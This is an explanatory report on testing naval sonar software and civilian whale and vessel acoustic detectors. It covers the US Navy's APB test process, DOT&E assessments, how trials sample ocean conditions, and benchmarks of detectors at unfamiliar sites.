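*Information Management* (Jacobus, Yan and Barrett, 2002) describes the process from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which helps run the tests. It covers the builds for submarine combat control, which adopted the process from the sonar builds.

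1. Algorithm survey. The Navy looks for promising methods in military research programmes and in industry. It judges how useful and mature each one is, how well it should perform and how much computing power it needs.
2. Algorithm testing. Developers submit their algorithms, and a working group runs them all on the same recordings with the same measures of performance. The recordings come from US submarine exercises and the Office of Naval Intelligence, so they contain real ocean noise and real targets. A peer review decides which algorithms go on.
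3. Integrated testing. An independent team plays recordings and artificial signals through the whole system. It checks that each algorithm still performs as it did in step 2 and that the new build is at least as good as the last one. Fleet representatives try the new features and comment on them.
4. Testing at sea. A crew uses the build on a submarine. The team checks the algorithms, watches how the crew works with them and collects calibrated recordings for later tests.

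A system that passes the sea test still needs separate certification from the programme office, which comes after the office has merged the build into the submarine's standard software. *Critical Challenges, Critical Solutions* (Newhall and Myles-Tochko, 2002) reports that reviewers can drop a technique or return it to its developer at every step. It calls sea testing vital because the ocean's physical processes are usually not well measured and sometimes not well understood.

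Jacobus and colleagues report that, in their experience, testing sonar algorithms on synthetic data did little to uncover problems or predict performance in the fleet. Artificial signals are useful in step 3 for checking particular features and adding scenarios that nobody has recorded, but they stress the system less because they lack the noise and signal dropouts of real recordings. Jacobus and colleagues give no figures for this, but their view fits the South China Sea benchmark, in which most networks lost far more accuracy at sea than in unseen simulated water.

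Navies add the recordings from each sea trial to an archive they use to test later builds, but the archive covers only the waters where trials took place. If most trials happen near the same few bases, a new build can match the old one on every recording and still be untested in most of the ocean.

### The eight faults of APB-99

The sea test of APB-99 revealed serious faults that people outside the test team had little or no warning of. A committee then examined why step 3 had not prepared them. *TEASG Step 3 Report on APB Step 3 Test, Evaluation, and Analysis* (Beasley, Colella and colleagues, 2000) traced eight faults back through the earlier tests.

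| Fault | What happened at sea | What the testers knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inkblot | Energy spread across many beams of the display | Seen in the laboratory and discussed, but not passed on |
| Washout | Traces faded to white stripes at certain ranges and bearings | Present in 1998 data from an older towed array, but not treated as serious |
| Range discrimination | One target appeared at several ranges at once | Seen in the laboratory and reported |
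| Trackers | They started unreliably and often lost the target | Some of the problems seen in the laboratory and reported |
| Normalisation | Operators could not switch the function on | Earlier faults seen and apparently fixed |
| "Sasquash" | Traces appeared and disappeared on the left and right displays | Nothing |
| Array shape | Sensors gave a wrong shape for the towed array | Nothing, because the laboratory could not replay the submarine's navigation data |
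| Barber pole | Parallel diagonal stripes crossed the display | Known from other sonars, but poorly understood |

Five of the eight had therefore already shown up in some form in laboratory tests. The test team had reported many of the problems at weekly meetings, which hardly anyone outside the tests attended.

The software was also incomplete when testing began on 1 June 1999, and the team went through more than seven versions of it. The team spent much of its effort getting a stable system ready for sea, which left less time to find out how well it performed.

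The team had real recordings from the newer towed array, the TB-29, but none of them produced the washout fault. Synthetic data could reproduce it, but nobody ran those scenarios because nobody thought the fault was important. Real recordings can therefore miss a problem too, if they leave out the conditions that cause it, and simulation is most useful when testers know which conditions to simulate.

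The testers also had almost no baseline for the TB-29. They based their expectations on the performance of the older TB-23, so they had little warning of problems specific to the new array. This is the sensor shift described earlier, although the system had no learned parts.

Beasley and colleagues recommended that developers finish checking new functions before step 3 begins and then change the build only to make essential fixes. The people who know each function best should help design tests that stress it, and operators should learn the new system before they test it. The laboratory needed a simulator that could produce multipath and several targets at once, and a way to feed in the submarine's course, speed and depth. The committee also wanted time after step 3 to fix faults and retest, followed by regression tests at the dockside before the submarine sailed.

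The committee did not ask why the faults arose, so we cannot tell from its findings how many depended on ocean conditions.

### Playing the same encounter to two versions

Sea tests are poor at showing whether one version is better than another. In a typical A-RCI test, two submarines search for each other in a set area. Over a decade in which the fleet received many upgrades, such tests never showed a statistically significant improvement.

 

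Khoury, Clutter and Lillard (2015), in *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests*, explain why a decade of sea tests was so uninformative. The Navy never compared two software versions in the same event, and each event had one target in one environment. If APB-09 was tested in one month and APB-11 in another, nobody could separate the effect of the software from the effect of ocean conditions.

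A test developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) brings fleet operators into a laboratory. US submarines can record the raw voltage from each hydrophone before the A-RCI sonar system processes it, so the laboratory can replay the same encounter through any version of the software. Operators sit at a mock-up of the sonar console and report when they detect the threat submarine. The Navy had already run such comparisons, but usually with only a few encounters, and it published the results long after the software had reached the fleet.

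The new test had 120 runs, 72 with the APB-11 software and 48 with APB-09. In each run, one operator watched one recording. Some recordings had no target, to check for false alarms. Switching the laboratory from one version to the other took about 12 hours, so the team grouped the runs by version to switch less often.

The measure, called ΔT, is the median time an operator takes to detect a submarine once its signal is available on the displays. The published coefficients give the following differences, each averaged over the other factors.

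| Comparison | Change in ΔT |
|---|---|
| APB-11 instead of APB-09 | 46% shorter |
| Nuclear instead of diesel submarine | 51% shorter |
| Loud instead of quiet target | 48% shorter |
| Array B instead of array A | 50% shorter |
| One step up a 20-step scale of operator proficiency | 7% shorter |

The 80% confidence interval for the reduction in detection time from APB-09 to APB-11 runs from about 30% to 58%. This was the first statistically significant improvement found in operational testing of A-RCI. In the same model, an eight-step increase in operator proficiency shortens detection time about as much as the software upgrade does. If the better operators had been assigned to the new version, the test would have confused their skill with the effect of the software.

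The analysis does not include ocean conditions among its factors. Replaying each recording on both versions makes the comparison fair, because the ocean is the same for both, but the analysis cannot show whether the gain was larger in winter water than in summer water. APB-11 did better on almost all the recordings. How reassuring that is depends on how varied the water in them was, which Khoury and colleagues do not describe.

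ΔT also doesn't capture most of the ways ocean conditions can make detection worse. Suppose a submarine's signal first appears on the display when the submarine is 20 kilometres away in one kind of water and 5 kilometres away in another, and the operator notices it five minutes later both times. ΔT is five minutes in both cases, even though the submarine got much closer before it was noticed in the second. In 2015, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), asked the Navy to reconsider ΔT in favour of a measure more closely tied to the mission. It also wanted the Navy to pay more attention to varying environmental conditions and to earlier detections at longer range.

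The 46% gain in the laboratory did not change DOT&E's overall assessment of APB-11. The office found that operators did better with the new build, but that its passive sonar was still effective only against older classes of submarine, and only in some environments.

### What happened to the sea tests

DOT&E's annual reports show how the testing of later builds went.

| Build | Laboratory comparison | Tests at sea | Public result |
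|---|---|---|---|
| APB-11 | 120 runs against APB-09 | Completed May 2013 to August 2014, with equipment failures | Effective against older submarines in some environments |
| APB-13 | Faster detection and classification than APB-11 | No test among many contacts | Effective against moderately quiet submarines |
| APB-15 | Began in June 2018, against APB-13 | Two days among many contacts by late 2018, none against an advanced diesel submarine | Analysis unfinished in the 2018 report |
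| APB-17 and APB-19 | Partly complete in 2022 | None, apart from data from a fleet exercise | Too little data for even a preliminary assessment |

In 2018 the Navy played recordings of non-US submarines to 20 fleet operators, using APB-13 and APB-15. DOT&E reported that the Navy had also planned to test APB-15 against an advanced diesel submarine during the RIMPAC exercise, but cancelled when the submarine became unavailable. DOT&E also reported that bad weather and a lack of submarines stopped another test three times in 2017. Stopping trials in bad weather skews the evidence, because the trials that go ahead take place in calmer seas than the fleet works in.

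Testing was in a worse state by 2022. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* reports that the laboratory test of the APB-17 and APB-19 software builds was incomplete because of poor connections between two test sites, and that the Navy had run no dedicated sea test. The Navy had data from a two-day exercise with an allied diesel submarine, but had cancelled a test among dense shipping because the submarine was needed elsewhere. Submarines had been carrying APB-17 since August 2019 and APB-19 since November 2020.

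By the time the Navy finished testing APB-09 in early fiscal 2012, the next build, APB-11, was too far along to use the results. DOT&E blamed a schedule-driven process and warned that the fleet takes on extra risk when it uses software before operational testing is complete.

During that period, the active mode of a hull-mounted array worked adequately in the developers' own tests, but its software failed to detect contacts in the operational test. DOT&E explained that the fault had not been apparent in the "more benign" environment of the earlier test. The Navy wrote a fix and checked it in the laboratory by replaying recorded data, but the fixed version still needed operational testing.

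The newest annual volume, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), has no chapter on A-RCI or on either of the other two sonars discussed below. The public therefore has no current assessment of them, though the Navy may still be testing them. Across all kinds of military systems, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It approved some test plans only with conditions, often because they left out operating environments such as the Arctic and the tropics.

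Pressure to move faster could widen these gaps. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in June 2026 that the push to field weapons quickly risks outpacing DOT&E's oversight, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### Sonars that worked in some waters

US destroyers and cruisers carry the AN/SQQ-89A(V)15, which combines a hull sonar, a towed array and other sensors. The Navy put the system's 2011 software on deployed ships before the main operational test. DOT&E's *AN/SQQ-89A(V)15 Integrated Undersea Warfare (USW) Combat System Suite* reports that an early assessment in 2014 found some ability to detect submarines in deep water. Four years later, DOT&E reported that submarine detection "met Navy requirements in one test environment".

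That sentence could mean that the sonar failed in other environments or that the Navy tested it in only one. Either way, it doesn't support applying the result elsewhere. The Navy also had no stand-in for midget submarines and small coastal diesel submarines, so it had not tested the sonar against them. These submarines operate in shallow coastal water, so a crew that met one could face a new target and unfamiliar acoustics at the same time. In 2020, DOT&E left its assessment largely unchanged. The Navy still had no stand-in, and it had cancelled a test of continuous active sonar because the necessary ships or other assets were unavailable.

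The P-8A patrol aircraft has a longer test record. Its Multistatic Active Coherent (MAC) system spreads two kinds of sonobuoy over a wide area, one to send out pulses and one to listen for echoes. DOT&E describes early tests on an older aircraft, the P-3C, in deep water off Jacksonville, Florida, and off southern California. The two coasts gave some variety, but the flights did not cover shallow water.

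Tests on the P-8A followed from March 2014 to February 2015. DOT&E concluded that MAC gave the aircraft a wide-area search capability in some environments but did not meet requirements in others. Both detection and clutter depended strongly on ocean conditions. Operators recognised only a small fraction of the valid submarine detections as possible targets, and spent time pursuing false targets.

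So the system often detected the submarine, but the person classifying the echoes then failed to tell it from clutter. Developers of learned classifiers want to automate this classification step. A test that scored only the processing's detections would have missed the failure, and testing in only one kind of clutter would have given a poor idea of how large the failure was.

The tool that crews used to plan a search had the same weakness, because it predicted detection from ocean databases that were incomplete for many areas where threat submarines might operate. It also lacked a good estimate of how often operators would recognise a submarine, so it overestimated performance. The Navy had earlier waived testing of the tool because its seabed database was so limited. DOT&E found the procedure for estimating conditions in the test areas too slow and complex for an ordinary aircrew.

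Later software added tools that help operators decide which contacts are real. The Navy planned 32 flights to test two of these upgrades, but it and DOT&E agreed to stop after 11. To make up for the missing flights, DOT&E's *Multistatic Active Coherent (MAC) System* uses recordings that fleet squadrons made during exercises and operations from 2015 to 2019. The tools improved detection in some environments, but MAC still did not meet its requirements in all environments.

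Fleet data are cheap and come from water where crews work. But they cover only the places where squadrons happened to fly, which weren't chosen to fill gaps in the test plan. Conditions that nobody planned for may be missing from both the fleet data and the planned tests. DOT&E noted, for instance, that the Navy kept delaying the development of MAC for deep water and convergence zones.

The next version, MAC-E, is meant to search faster, reduce clutter and give operators better displays, according to *U.S. Navy Tests MAC-E Signal Processing System for P-8A Poseidon* (The Aviationist, 2025).

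Similarly, after an early assessment of Knifefish, an underwater vehicle that searches for mines, DOT&E recommended testing it in new environments, Defense Daily reported.

### Spreading a trial over layers, depths and weather

The US Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR, aims to test in conditions as close as possible to those expected in nature and in combat (*Test Planning Handbook*, 2024). A trial can sample only a few of those conditions, so the choice matters. An IDA briefing (2014) on testing a mine-neutralisation system lists ocean depth, current, sea state, seabed, water clarity and wind speed as conditions to consider. For a long-range sonar, testers should also consider the depth of the mixed layer.

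An invented example shows how designers save runs and what the saving can cost. A navy wants to know how the mixed layer, the water depth and the sea state affect detection range. Two levels of each make eight combinations. If it can afford only four, it can pick them so that every pair of levels occurs once:

| Trial | Mixed layer | Water | Sea | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | Shelf | Rough | 4 km |
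| 2 | 80 m | Shelf | Calm | 12 km |
| 3 | 20 m | Deep | Calm | 20 km |
| 4 | 80 m | Deep | Rough | 18 km |

The average range is 15 kilometres with the deeper layer and 12 with the shallower one, but these four results don't establish that the layer caused the 3-kilometre difference. The results would be the same if the layer had no effect and rough seas shortened the range by 8 kilometres on the shelf but only 2 in deep water. It is quite plausible that rough seas have a larger effect on the shelf, because sound hits the surface more often in shallow water. Running all eight combinations would separate the two explanations.

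Nature may not supply all eight. The wind that raises the waves also stirs the water, so a rough sea seldom lies over a 20-metre layer for long. The IDA briefing warns that environmental factors may be correlated and recommends checking for this before trusting the analysis. The usual check is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between two factors. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 5.3, so the trial needs about five times as many runs to measure each effect as precisely as it could with unrelated factors.

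Trial designers set the water depth by choosing the site and influence the layer by choosing the season, but they have little control over the sea state. The trial team therefore measures temperature, salinity, wind and waves throughout, and uses the measured values in the analysis instead of the planned ones.

Conditions also stay much the same for a whole day, so extra runs on that day add little information. Suppose detection range varies with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres from day to day, and another 2 kilometres between runs on the same day. A four-day trial, with two days for each kind of layer and eight runs a day, would measure the layer's effect with a standard error of 2.1 kilometres. Doubling the runs per day would barely change that, but spreading the original 32 runs over eight days would reduce it to 1.6 kilometres.

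Comparing two versions of the software is much easier. If each version gets half of every day's runs, the day's conditions affect both equally, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.7 kilometres. A short trial can therefore show that a new version beats the old one in that week's conditions, but it provides almost no evidence about performance in other conditions.

Replaying recordings in the laboratory is a cheaper way to cover more conditions, provided that each recording has a log of the sound speed profile and the weather. The IDA test of APB-11 had eight combinations of target type, noise and array. Testing each with two shapes of sound speed profile would make 16 combinations, and 120 runs split between two software versions would give each version fewer than four runs per combination. Replay suits passive sonar better than active sonar because a recording contains echoes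 only of the pulse that the sonar sent.

### What official guidance asks of AI

Military guidance on AI sets general goals for testing. In its 2020 AI principles, the US Defense Department called for testing AI within explicit, well-defined uses throughout its life, and NATO adopted very similar wording in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence was more specific about change in its 2022 principles, calling for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly as the system learns or moves into new contexts.

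A US directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, went further on software updates. It required regression testing after changes, to confirm that safety features still worked, and more testing for any new operating state. It would not normally cover a sonar classifier that only advises an operator. None of these documents specifies how many seasons, seabeds or sea states a test should include, so each programme decides.

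US test policy may soon change, although none of the measures below is specific to AI. In its 2026 report, DOT&E says it and its partners plan to overhaul the policy and use data from a system's whole life, including early use by the forces. It also wants software to include diagnostics that reveal problems early. For a sonar classifier, these could include the out-of-distribution scores described earlier. DOT&E rejected test documents that lacked the resources to check simulations against reality. GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy require repeated rounds of testing, digital twins (detailed computer models of a system) and continuing user input.

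The four-step process would need changes before it could test learned models well. Its common recordings are a fair test for a beamformer, which learns nothing from them. But a learned classifier may have trained on recordings from the same exercise, or of the same submarine in another exercise, so the Navy would have to withhold from developers all recordings of some submarines and all recordings from some trials. Step 3 also freezes the build on the assumption that the software won't change afterwards. Models retrained during an operation, as in SensorMAX and Project AMMO, would differ from the tested version within a flight or a week.

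Changes to conventional software can also cause problems for a learned classifier. If a new build changes how the sonar removes background noise, the classifier's input changes even if the ocean and the ships stay the same. A navy that updates its signal processing every two years would have to retest every classifier that depends on it after each update.

### The Voyant demonstration

A British project in 2026 combined the two kinds of software. The UK company Voyant worked with the Ministry of Defence, the Royal Navy and Thales UK to connect its tracking software to the Thales S2087 sonar. The output goes to an AI decision aid from another company, Mind Foundry, according to a company press release published in Naval News, *VOYANT Demonstrates Software-Defined Approach to Strengthen ASW Operations* (2026).

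Voyant's part is a particle filter, a statistical method that need not involve training. It keeps many guesses about where a contact is and how it is moving. When a new measurement arrives, the filter gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it well and replaces the poor ones. It can therefore build up a track for a weak contact that appears in only some of the measurements.

The company reports better tracking of weak and distant contacts and more confidence in classification. It does not report the accuracy, the false-alarm rate, or the water, season and targets involved. Greater confidence is not evidence of greater accuracy. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together but provides no public evidence about distribution shift.

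A useful follow-up would replay the same recordings through the decision aid with and without the new tracker. If the aid was trained on the old tracker's output, a better tracker could make the aid's labels worse until the aid is retrained.

### What secrecy hides

DOT&E puts its detailed results in classified reports. In the public versions, it reports that a sonar works "in some environments" without naming them, understandably, since a list of the waters where it fails would help an opponent. IDA likewise calls its arrays A and B and gives detection times in arbitrary units. Readers can learn that detection became 46% faster, but not whether the time fell from ten minutes to five or from two hours to about one.

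Even less is publicly known about how navies test learned models. Outsiders can't check whether a test submarine was also in the training data, or whether the training and test recordings came from the same season. Removing these kinds of overlap cut published ship-classification scores from above 95% to below 70%.

Navies could publish some of this at little risk. They could state how many independent encounters, seasons and types of seabed a test included, and whether every test submarine was absent from the classifier's training data, without naming a place or giving a detection range.

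## How do civilian monitoring programmes test their whale and vessel detectors?

Civilian programmes publish much of what navies keep secret. They leave hydrophones at many sites for months or years, release labelled recordings, and often have analysts check what the software detects. Outsiders can therefore test a detector at a site that was not in its training data. Most of this work is on whales, but ship classifiers face the same changes in water, noise and equipment from site to site.

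### What an error costs

Some detectors help protect whales from ships. Ruiz, Castellote and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* that timely alerts about the endangered Southern Resident killer whales of the eastern North Pacific inform speed and approach limits for vessels. If the detector misses a call, ships may pass the whales at full speed. A false alarm wastes an expert's time, or slows ships unnecessarily if nobody checks it.

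In a population survey, researchers count calls over months to estimate how many animals are present, so a single error hardly matters. If a detector always misses half the calls, they can correct for this by doubling the count. A miss rate that differs between sites or seasons is a more serious problem, because researchers can mistake the resulting difference in counts for whales moving.

In marine protected areas, vessel detectors can reveal boats that do not broadcast their position over AIS. Decrop and colleagues note that fishing boats under 15 metres are exempt from using AIS, and cite a finding that 83% of vessels in shallow Danish waters lack it. A missed boat may be fishing illegally, and a false alarm could send out a patrol unnecessarily. These detectors are hard to test because the labels also come from AIS, so a correct detection of a boat without AIS counts as an error.

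Decrop and colleagues trained their distance classifier at two Belgian stations, in 23 and 35 metres of water, then tested it on recordings from a site about 140 metres deep in the Strait of Georgia. Most of its estimates fell between 1 and 4 kilometres, although every vessel was within 2 kilometres. They conclude that such a network may need retraining for each region.

### Humpback calls from nine domains

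In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for the Cross-Dataset Detection of Humpback Whale Calls* (2023), Napoli and White tested humpback detectors on recordings from unfamiliar projects. They collected about 100 minutes of audio from 13 sources, including recordings from the Caribbean, Antarctica and Madagascar. They grouped the sources into nine domains, each with humpback calls and other sounds, such as seals, other whales and electrical interference. In the main test, they trained the network on eight domains and used it to classify clips from the ninth, repeating this with each domain as the test set.

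Napoli and White measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of humpback clips detected and the share of other clips correctly rejected. They found no agreed standard for such detectors. Drawing on earlier research, they set 87% as the minimum and counted anything above 90% as good.

They compared ordinary training with eight methods of unsupervised domain adaptation. Most align the network's internal features across the old and new domains, and all then train a new final layer on the labelled clips.

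With eight training domains, adaptation barely improved on ordinary training. Ordinary training and three of the adaptive methods exceeded 87%, but the best adaptive method gained at most 0.2 percentage points. Every adaptive method did worse than ordinary training on at least one domain, and some made the network useless for recognising humpbacks. Napoli and White tried adversarial training separately, and it failed completely, perhaps because they had too little data for it.

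Adaptation helped much more when training data came from few places. A network trained on a single domain performed much worse elsewhere. The best adaptive method recovered 14 points, but this did not make up for the lack of varied data. The benefit shrank as Napoli and White added domains. With six domains, it was no longer significant, and accuracy had stopped rising for most methods.

The figure of six domains does not apply generally. For most methods, accuracy fell when the number of domains rose from four to five, so the choice of recordings also matters. More domains usually meant more clips too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

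A comparison with a much larger network suggests that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. The larger network has 25.6 million parameters and was trained on 187,000 hours of sound from one monitoring programme in the Pacific. Napoli and White's network has 7,154 parameters and was trained on less than two hours of sound, yet it was clearly more accurate across the nine domains. Part of the gap may come from the detection threshold, because the larger network's developers had set a different one for each site and Napoli and White used the average.

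Napoli and White found no pattern that predicted which adaptation method would work in which domain, so a crew or survey team could not easily tell when to use adaptation. Balanced accuracy also does not account for how rare calls are. If 6% of clips contain calls, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the clips with calls and 90% of those without still raises nearly two false alarms for every correct detection.

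### Competitions with hidden test sites

BioDCASE's *Supervised Detection of Strongly-Labelled Whale Calls* sets out the rules of a public competition held in 2025. Teams had to find Antarctic blue and fin whale calls in continuous recordings, where calls fill about 6% of the time. They received 1,880 hours of labelled sound from 11 site-years (a site-year is one site's recordings from one year), with eight for training and three for validation.

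The organisers then scored every system on two more site-years, whose labels they withheld. One came from Kerguelen, a site that also appears in the training data but in a different year. The other came from a site absent from the training data. They used the F-score,

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where precision, P, is the share of detections that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of calls detected. If a system reported three detections for one call, two counted as false alarms, since duplicates would inflate a population estimate.

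In *BioDCASE*, Parcerisas, Jean-Labadye and colleagues report that six teams made 12 submissions and that only one model beat the organisers' baseline, an off-the-shelf image detector called YOLOv11. The table combines BioDCASE's published hidden-test results with validation scores that the developers calculated themselves. All figures are percentages.

| System | F-score, validation | F-score, hidden test | Recall, hidden test | Precision, hidden test |
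|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three combined transformers (winner) | 64 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 52.5 |
| YOLOv11 baseline | 43 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 48.0 |
| Whale-VAD, best of three entries | 44 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Modified YOLOv11 | 59 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 70.8 |

The modified YOLOv11 beat the baseline by 16 points in validation but trailed it by 31 points on the hidden test. Most of its detections were correct, but it missed 95% of the calls. Its developer had set the confidence thresholds using the validation data, and they may have been too high for the new recordings, which would produce this pattern.

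A new year at a familiar site was not clearly easier than a new site. Of the 13 systems, including the baseline, eight scored lower at the new site and five scored lower at Kerguelen, the familiar one. The test had only one site-year of each kind, so the difference could also depend on the noise or the number of calls in those recordings.

Changes in labelling may explain part of the drop. Each original site-year had a single expert annotator, and experts label differently. Some mark each fragment of a broken-up call, while others mark the whole call once. They also disagree about whether a faint second call is an echo or another whale, so multipath affects the labels as well as the sound. For the hidden test, several annotators relabelled all the recordings and double-checked the cases with the most disagreement.

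The 2026 competition has a larger hidden test of four site-years and 795 hours (BioDCASE, 2026). In *NAVE*, Nagl, Primus and Widmer (2026) describe a detector they built for the competition. It scored 51.8% on the three validation site-years, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier system they cite. They set its thresholds for each site-year using only the other two, but they used all three to choose which version of the network to keep. The score therefore does not measure performance at an unseen site, and they expect such sites to require further adaptation.

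Removing a site's background noise can also remove part of the signal. One of NAVE's inputs divides the sound at each frequency by a running average over roughly the last 0.8 seconds, which suppresses steady noise. Adding this input raised the F-score for short, faint calls known as D-calls from 15.5% to 26.9%, but lowered it for long blue whale calls from 47.2% to 40.0%, because a long steady tone raises the average it is divided by. A similar filter could weaken the steady tones that identify a ship's machinery.

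### Familiar sites and rare calls

Rasmussen, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *GetNetUPAM*, tested a blue whale D-call detector on three site-years from the same Antarctic archive. They varied how much training data came from other years at the same sites.

| Test site-year | Other years from that site in training | D-calls in test | F-score | False alarms per hour at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
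| Kerguelen 2015 | 2 | 1,180 | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| Casey 2017 | 1 | 553 | 73.3% | 12.9 |
| Balleny Islands 2015 | 0 | 47 | 47.4% | 1.7 |

The detector had its lowest F-score at the unfamiliar site, even though that site had the fewest false alarms per hour. Calls were so rare there that even a few false alarms made up a large share of the detections. The F-score therefore cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar site from that of rare calls. Comparing false alarms per hour at a fixed recall of 90% is fairer, but finding the threshold that gives this recall requires labels from the test site, which a new deployment does not have.

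Rasmussen and colleagues also trained a network to identify which site and year a one-minute clip came from, and it was right about 98% of the time. They attribute its accuracy to cues such as background noise and the hydrophone's characteristics, so splitting these clips at random between training and test sets would cause data leakage too.

### Why equal call counts can mean different numbers of whales

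Even a detector that makes no false alarms does not count whales. *Estimating animal population density using passive acoustics* describes the corrections needed to convert a number of calls into a density of animals:

D = n(1 − f) / (a P T c)

Here n is the number of detections, f the share of them that are false, a the area covered, P the probability of detecting a call made in that area, T the recording time in hours, and c the number of calls per whale per hour. If whales are spread evenly within a distance w of the hydrophone, then

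P = (2/w²) ∫₀ʷ g(r) r dr

where g(r) is the probability of detecting a call from distance r.

Suppose a hydrophone at a quiet site detects every call within 16 kilometres and none beyond. P, the probability of detecting a call made within 20 kilometres, is then 0.64. At a site with 10 dB more noise, assuming spherical spreading, the range falls to about 5 kilometres and P to 0.064. If each hydrophone records 1,000 detections in 100 hours, 4% of them false, and each whale calls 1.5 times an hour, there are 10 whales within 20 kilometres of the quiet hydrophone and 100 within 20 kilometres of the noisy one.

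In practice g(r) falls gradually with distance and depends on direction. *The influence of sea ice on the detection of bowhead whale calls* describes estimating P by Monte Carlo simulation adapted to how sound travels at each site. In such a simulation, software places calls at random positions, calculates how loud each would be at the hydrophone, and counts how many would stand out from the local noise.

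The result also depends on whether an analyst or a detector is listening. *Modeling the detection range of pulsed calls from resident killer whale* assumes that a call must be 5 dB above the noise to be detected, but suggests that the threshold would be closer to 0 dB if an analyst reviewed all the sound. Under spherical spreading, a threshold 5 dB lower would let the analyst detect calls at 1.8 times the range and over about three times the area. A survey that replaced its analysts with a detector halfway through could therefore show a false decline in whales.

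The same study found that listening stations in British Columbia would work best in summer, and better at some locations than others. But off north-west Britain, the July sound speed profile greatly increased the loss of sound over an absorbent seabed. A seasonal correction from one coast could therefore worsen estimates on another.

In *Large-scale bioacoustic detection using semantic segmentation*, Japnanto, Saoulis and colleagues (2026) trained a fin whale detector on hydrophone recordings from one station in the Azores, then applied it to seismometers on the seabed across the eastern North Atlantic. Precision was 94% at the training station and 97% across 16 stations in the new network. Recall fell from 80% to 33%, ranging from 9% to 53% between stations. The missed calls were mostly faint. The sensor type and the annotator changed as well as the water, so the drop is not due to the ocean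 alone.

Correcting for these error rates can reverse a comparison between stations. Over about a year, the detector made more than three times as many detections at station UP25 (152,890) as at UP11 (45,175), but its recall was 53% at UP25 and only 9% at UP11. Dividing the number of correct detections by recall gives about 280,000 calls at UP25 and 470,000 at UP11. These estimates are rough, because the recall figure for UP11 comes from 493 labelled calls and may not hold all year. They also leave out calls too faint for the annotator to see.

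Japnanto and colleagues are cautious about their own seasonal pattern for this reason. Calling rose first at the north-western stations and later at the south-eastern ones, which could reflect whales moving south, but changes in noise and propagation could also contribute.

The calling rate, c, can vary too. Fin whales in these recordings typically left 12, 16 or 20 seconds between notes, and the most common interval changed during the season. A whale singing without a break produces 300 notes an hour at 12-second intervals but 180 at 20-second intervals. *Beaked whale dive behavior and acoustic detection range off Louisiana* recommends estimating density with inputs specific to the place and the population.

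### Analysts who check the detections

Near-real-time systems send possible calls to an analyst before anyone acts on them. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI, 2026) publishes analysts' notes explaining their decisions. In May 2026, an analyst scored a right whale as "possibly detected" partly because one classified call was well shaped and had good amplitude. The analyst noted that another call was too short and a third had a ragged shape and low amplitude. In August, WHOI's analysts dismissed several automatic right whale and sei whale classifications as noise.

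Ruiz and colleagues' killer whale detector had an F-score of 95.6% on a benchmark from 32 hydrophone deployments. They didn't split any sound file between the training and test data, but files from the same deployment could appear in both. The team then ran the detector live in Puget Sound, near Seattle, and experts checked 1,173 of its detections from two days. About 67 contained killer whales, and most of the rest were background noise such as tones from ships' propulsion.

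| Version | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the benchmark only | 27.7% | 75.4% | 40.5% |
| After one round of retraining | 100% | 38.5% | 55.6% |
| After further retraining | 97.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% |

The team retrained only the last part of the network, using expert-confirmed detections mixed with some of the original training data. The final version raised almost no false alarms but missed more of the verified calls than the original did. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. For an endangered population, missing a whale may be worse than having an expert spend a few extra minutes checking false alarms.

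The recall figures cover only sound that the first deployed version had flagged, because nobody reviewed the rest. True recall could be much lower. The team had also found no Southern Residents during the deployment, so the live test provides little evidence of how well the detector recognises the population it is mainly meant to protect.

Ruiz and colleagues built a second network to identify which population a killer whale belongs to, and set a confidence threshold below which it should give no answer. The threshold did not replace expert judgement. The network answered for 76.6% of the clips that annotators had assigned to a population, but also for 65.0% of those they had left unassigned. The team recommends resetting the threshold with labelled data from each new site.

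How much review is needed depends on the question. *Migrating eastern North Pacific gray whale call and blow rates* needed counts, so its analysts checked every detection, then corrected the totals for propagation and background noise. If a programme only needs to know whether whales were present on a given day, an analyst can stop at the first confirmed call. At a precision of 27.7%, that takes an average of three or four checks on a day with many detected calls. Macklin, Moors-Murphy and Leonard (2026), in *Increasing Efficiency of Detection and Validation of Baleen Whale Call Presence*, study how to make this checking more efficient for sei whales off Atlantic Canada.

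### Which practices could navies adopt?

A navy could run a hidden test like BioDCASE's without publishing anything. An independent team would withhold the labels for several site-years, developers would submit their systems' outputs, and the team would report detection and false-alarm rates for each site. Adding new site-years every year would limit how much developers could gradually fit their models to the test.

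Navies could also estimate the probability of detection for each search, since it determines how strongly an hour without a detection suggests that no target was there. The estimate would need to include how often the classifier recognises a target whose sound has reached the sensor. The P-8A's planning tool could not estimate the equivalent rate well for human operators.

Analysts should also listen to a random sample of the sound that the classifier did not flag. If they find no target in 300 three-second clips from one day, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that day's unflagged clips contain one. A day has 28,800 such clips, so up to about 290 could still contain a missed target. The check can reveal that a classifier is missing a steady stream of calls, but it can't rule out that the classifier missed a submarine passing once, briefly.

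Other civilian practices depend on sharing data. BioDCASE could compare systems from six teams because anyone could download the training recordings, and Napoli and White assembled their varied domains largely from free archives. One navy may not have recordings from enough places, though allies could pool theirs. Even then, targets would be scarce. A navy may have only a few dozen encounters with a given class of submarine, whereas the 2025 competition provided more than 75,000 labelled calls. Navies could still use the open whale and ship recordings to check whether a new adaptation method works at unfamiliar sites before trying it on classified data.
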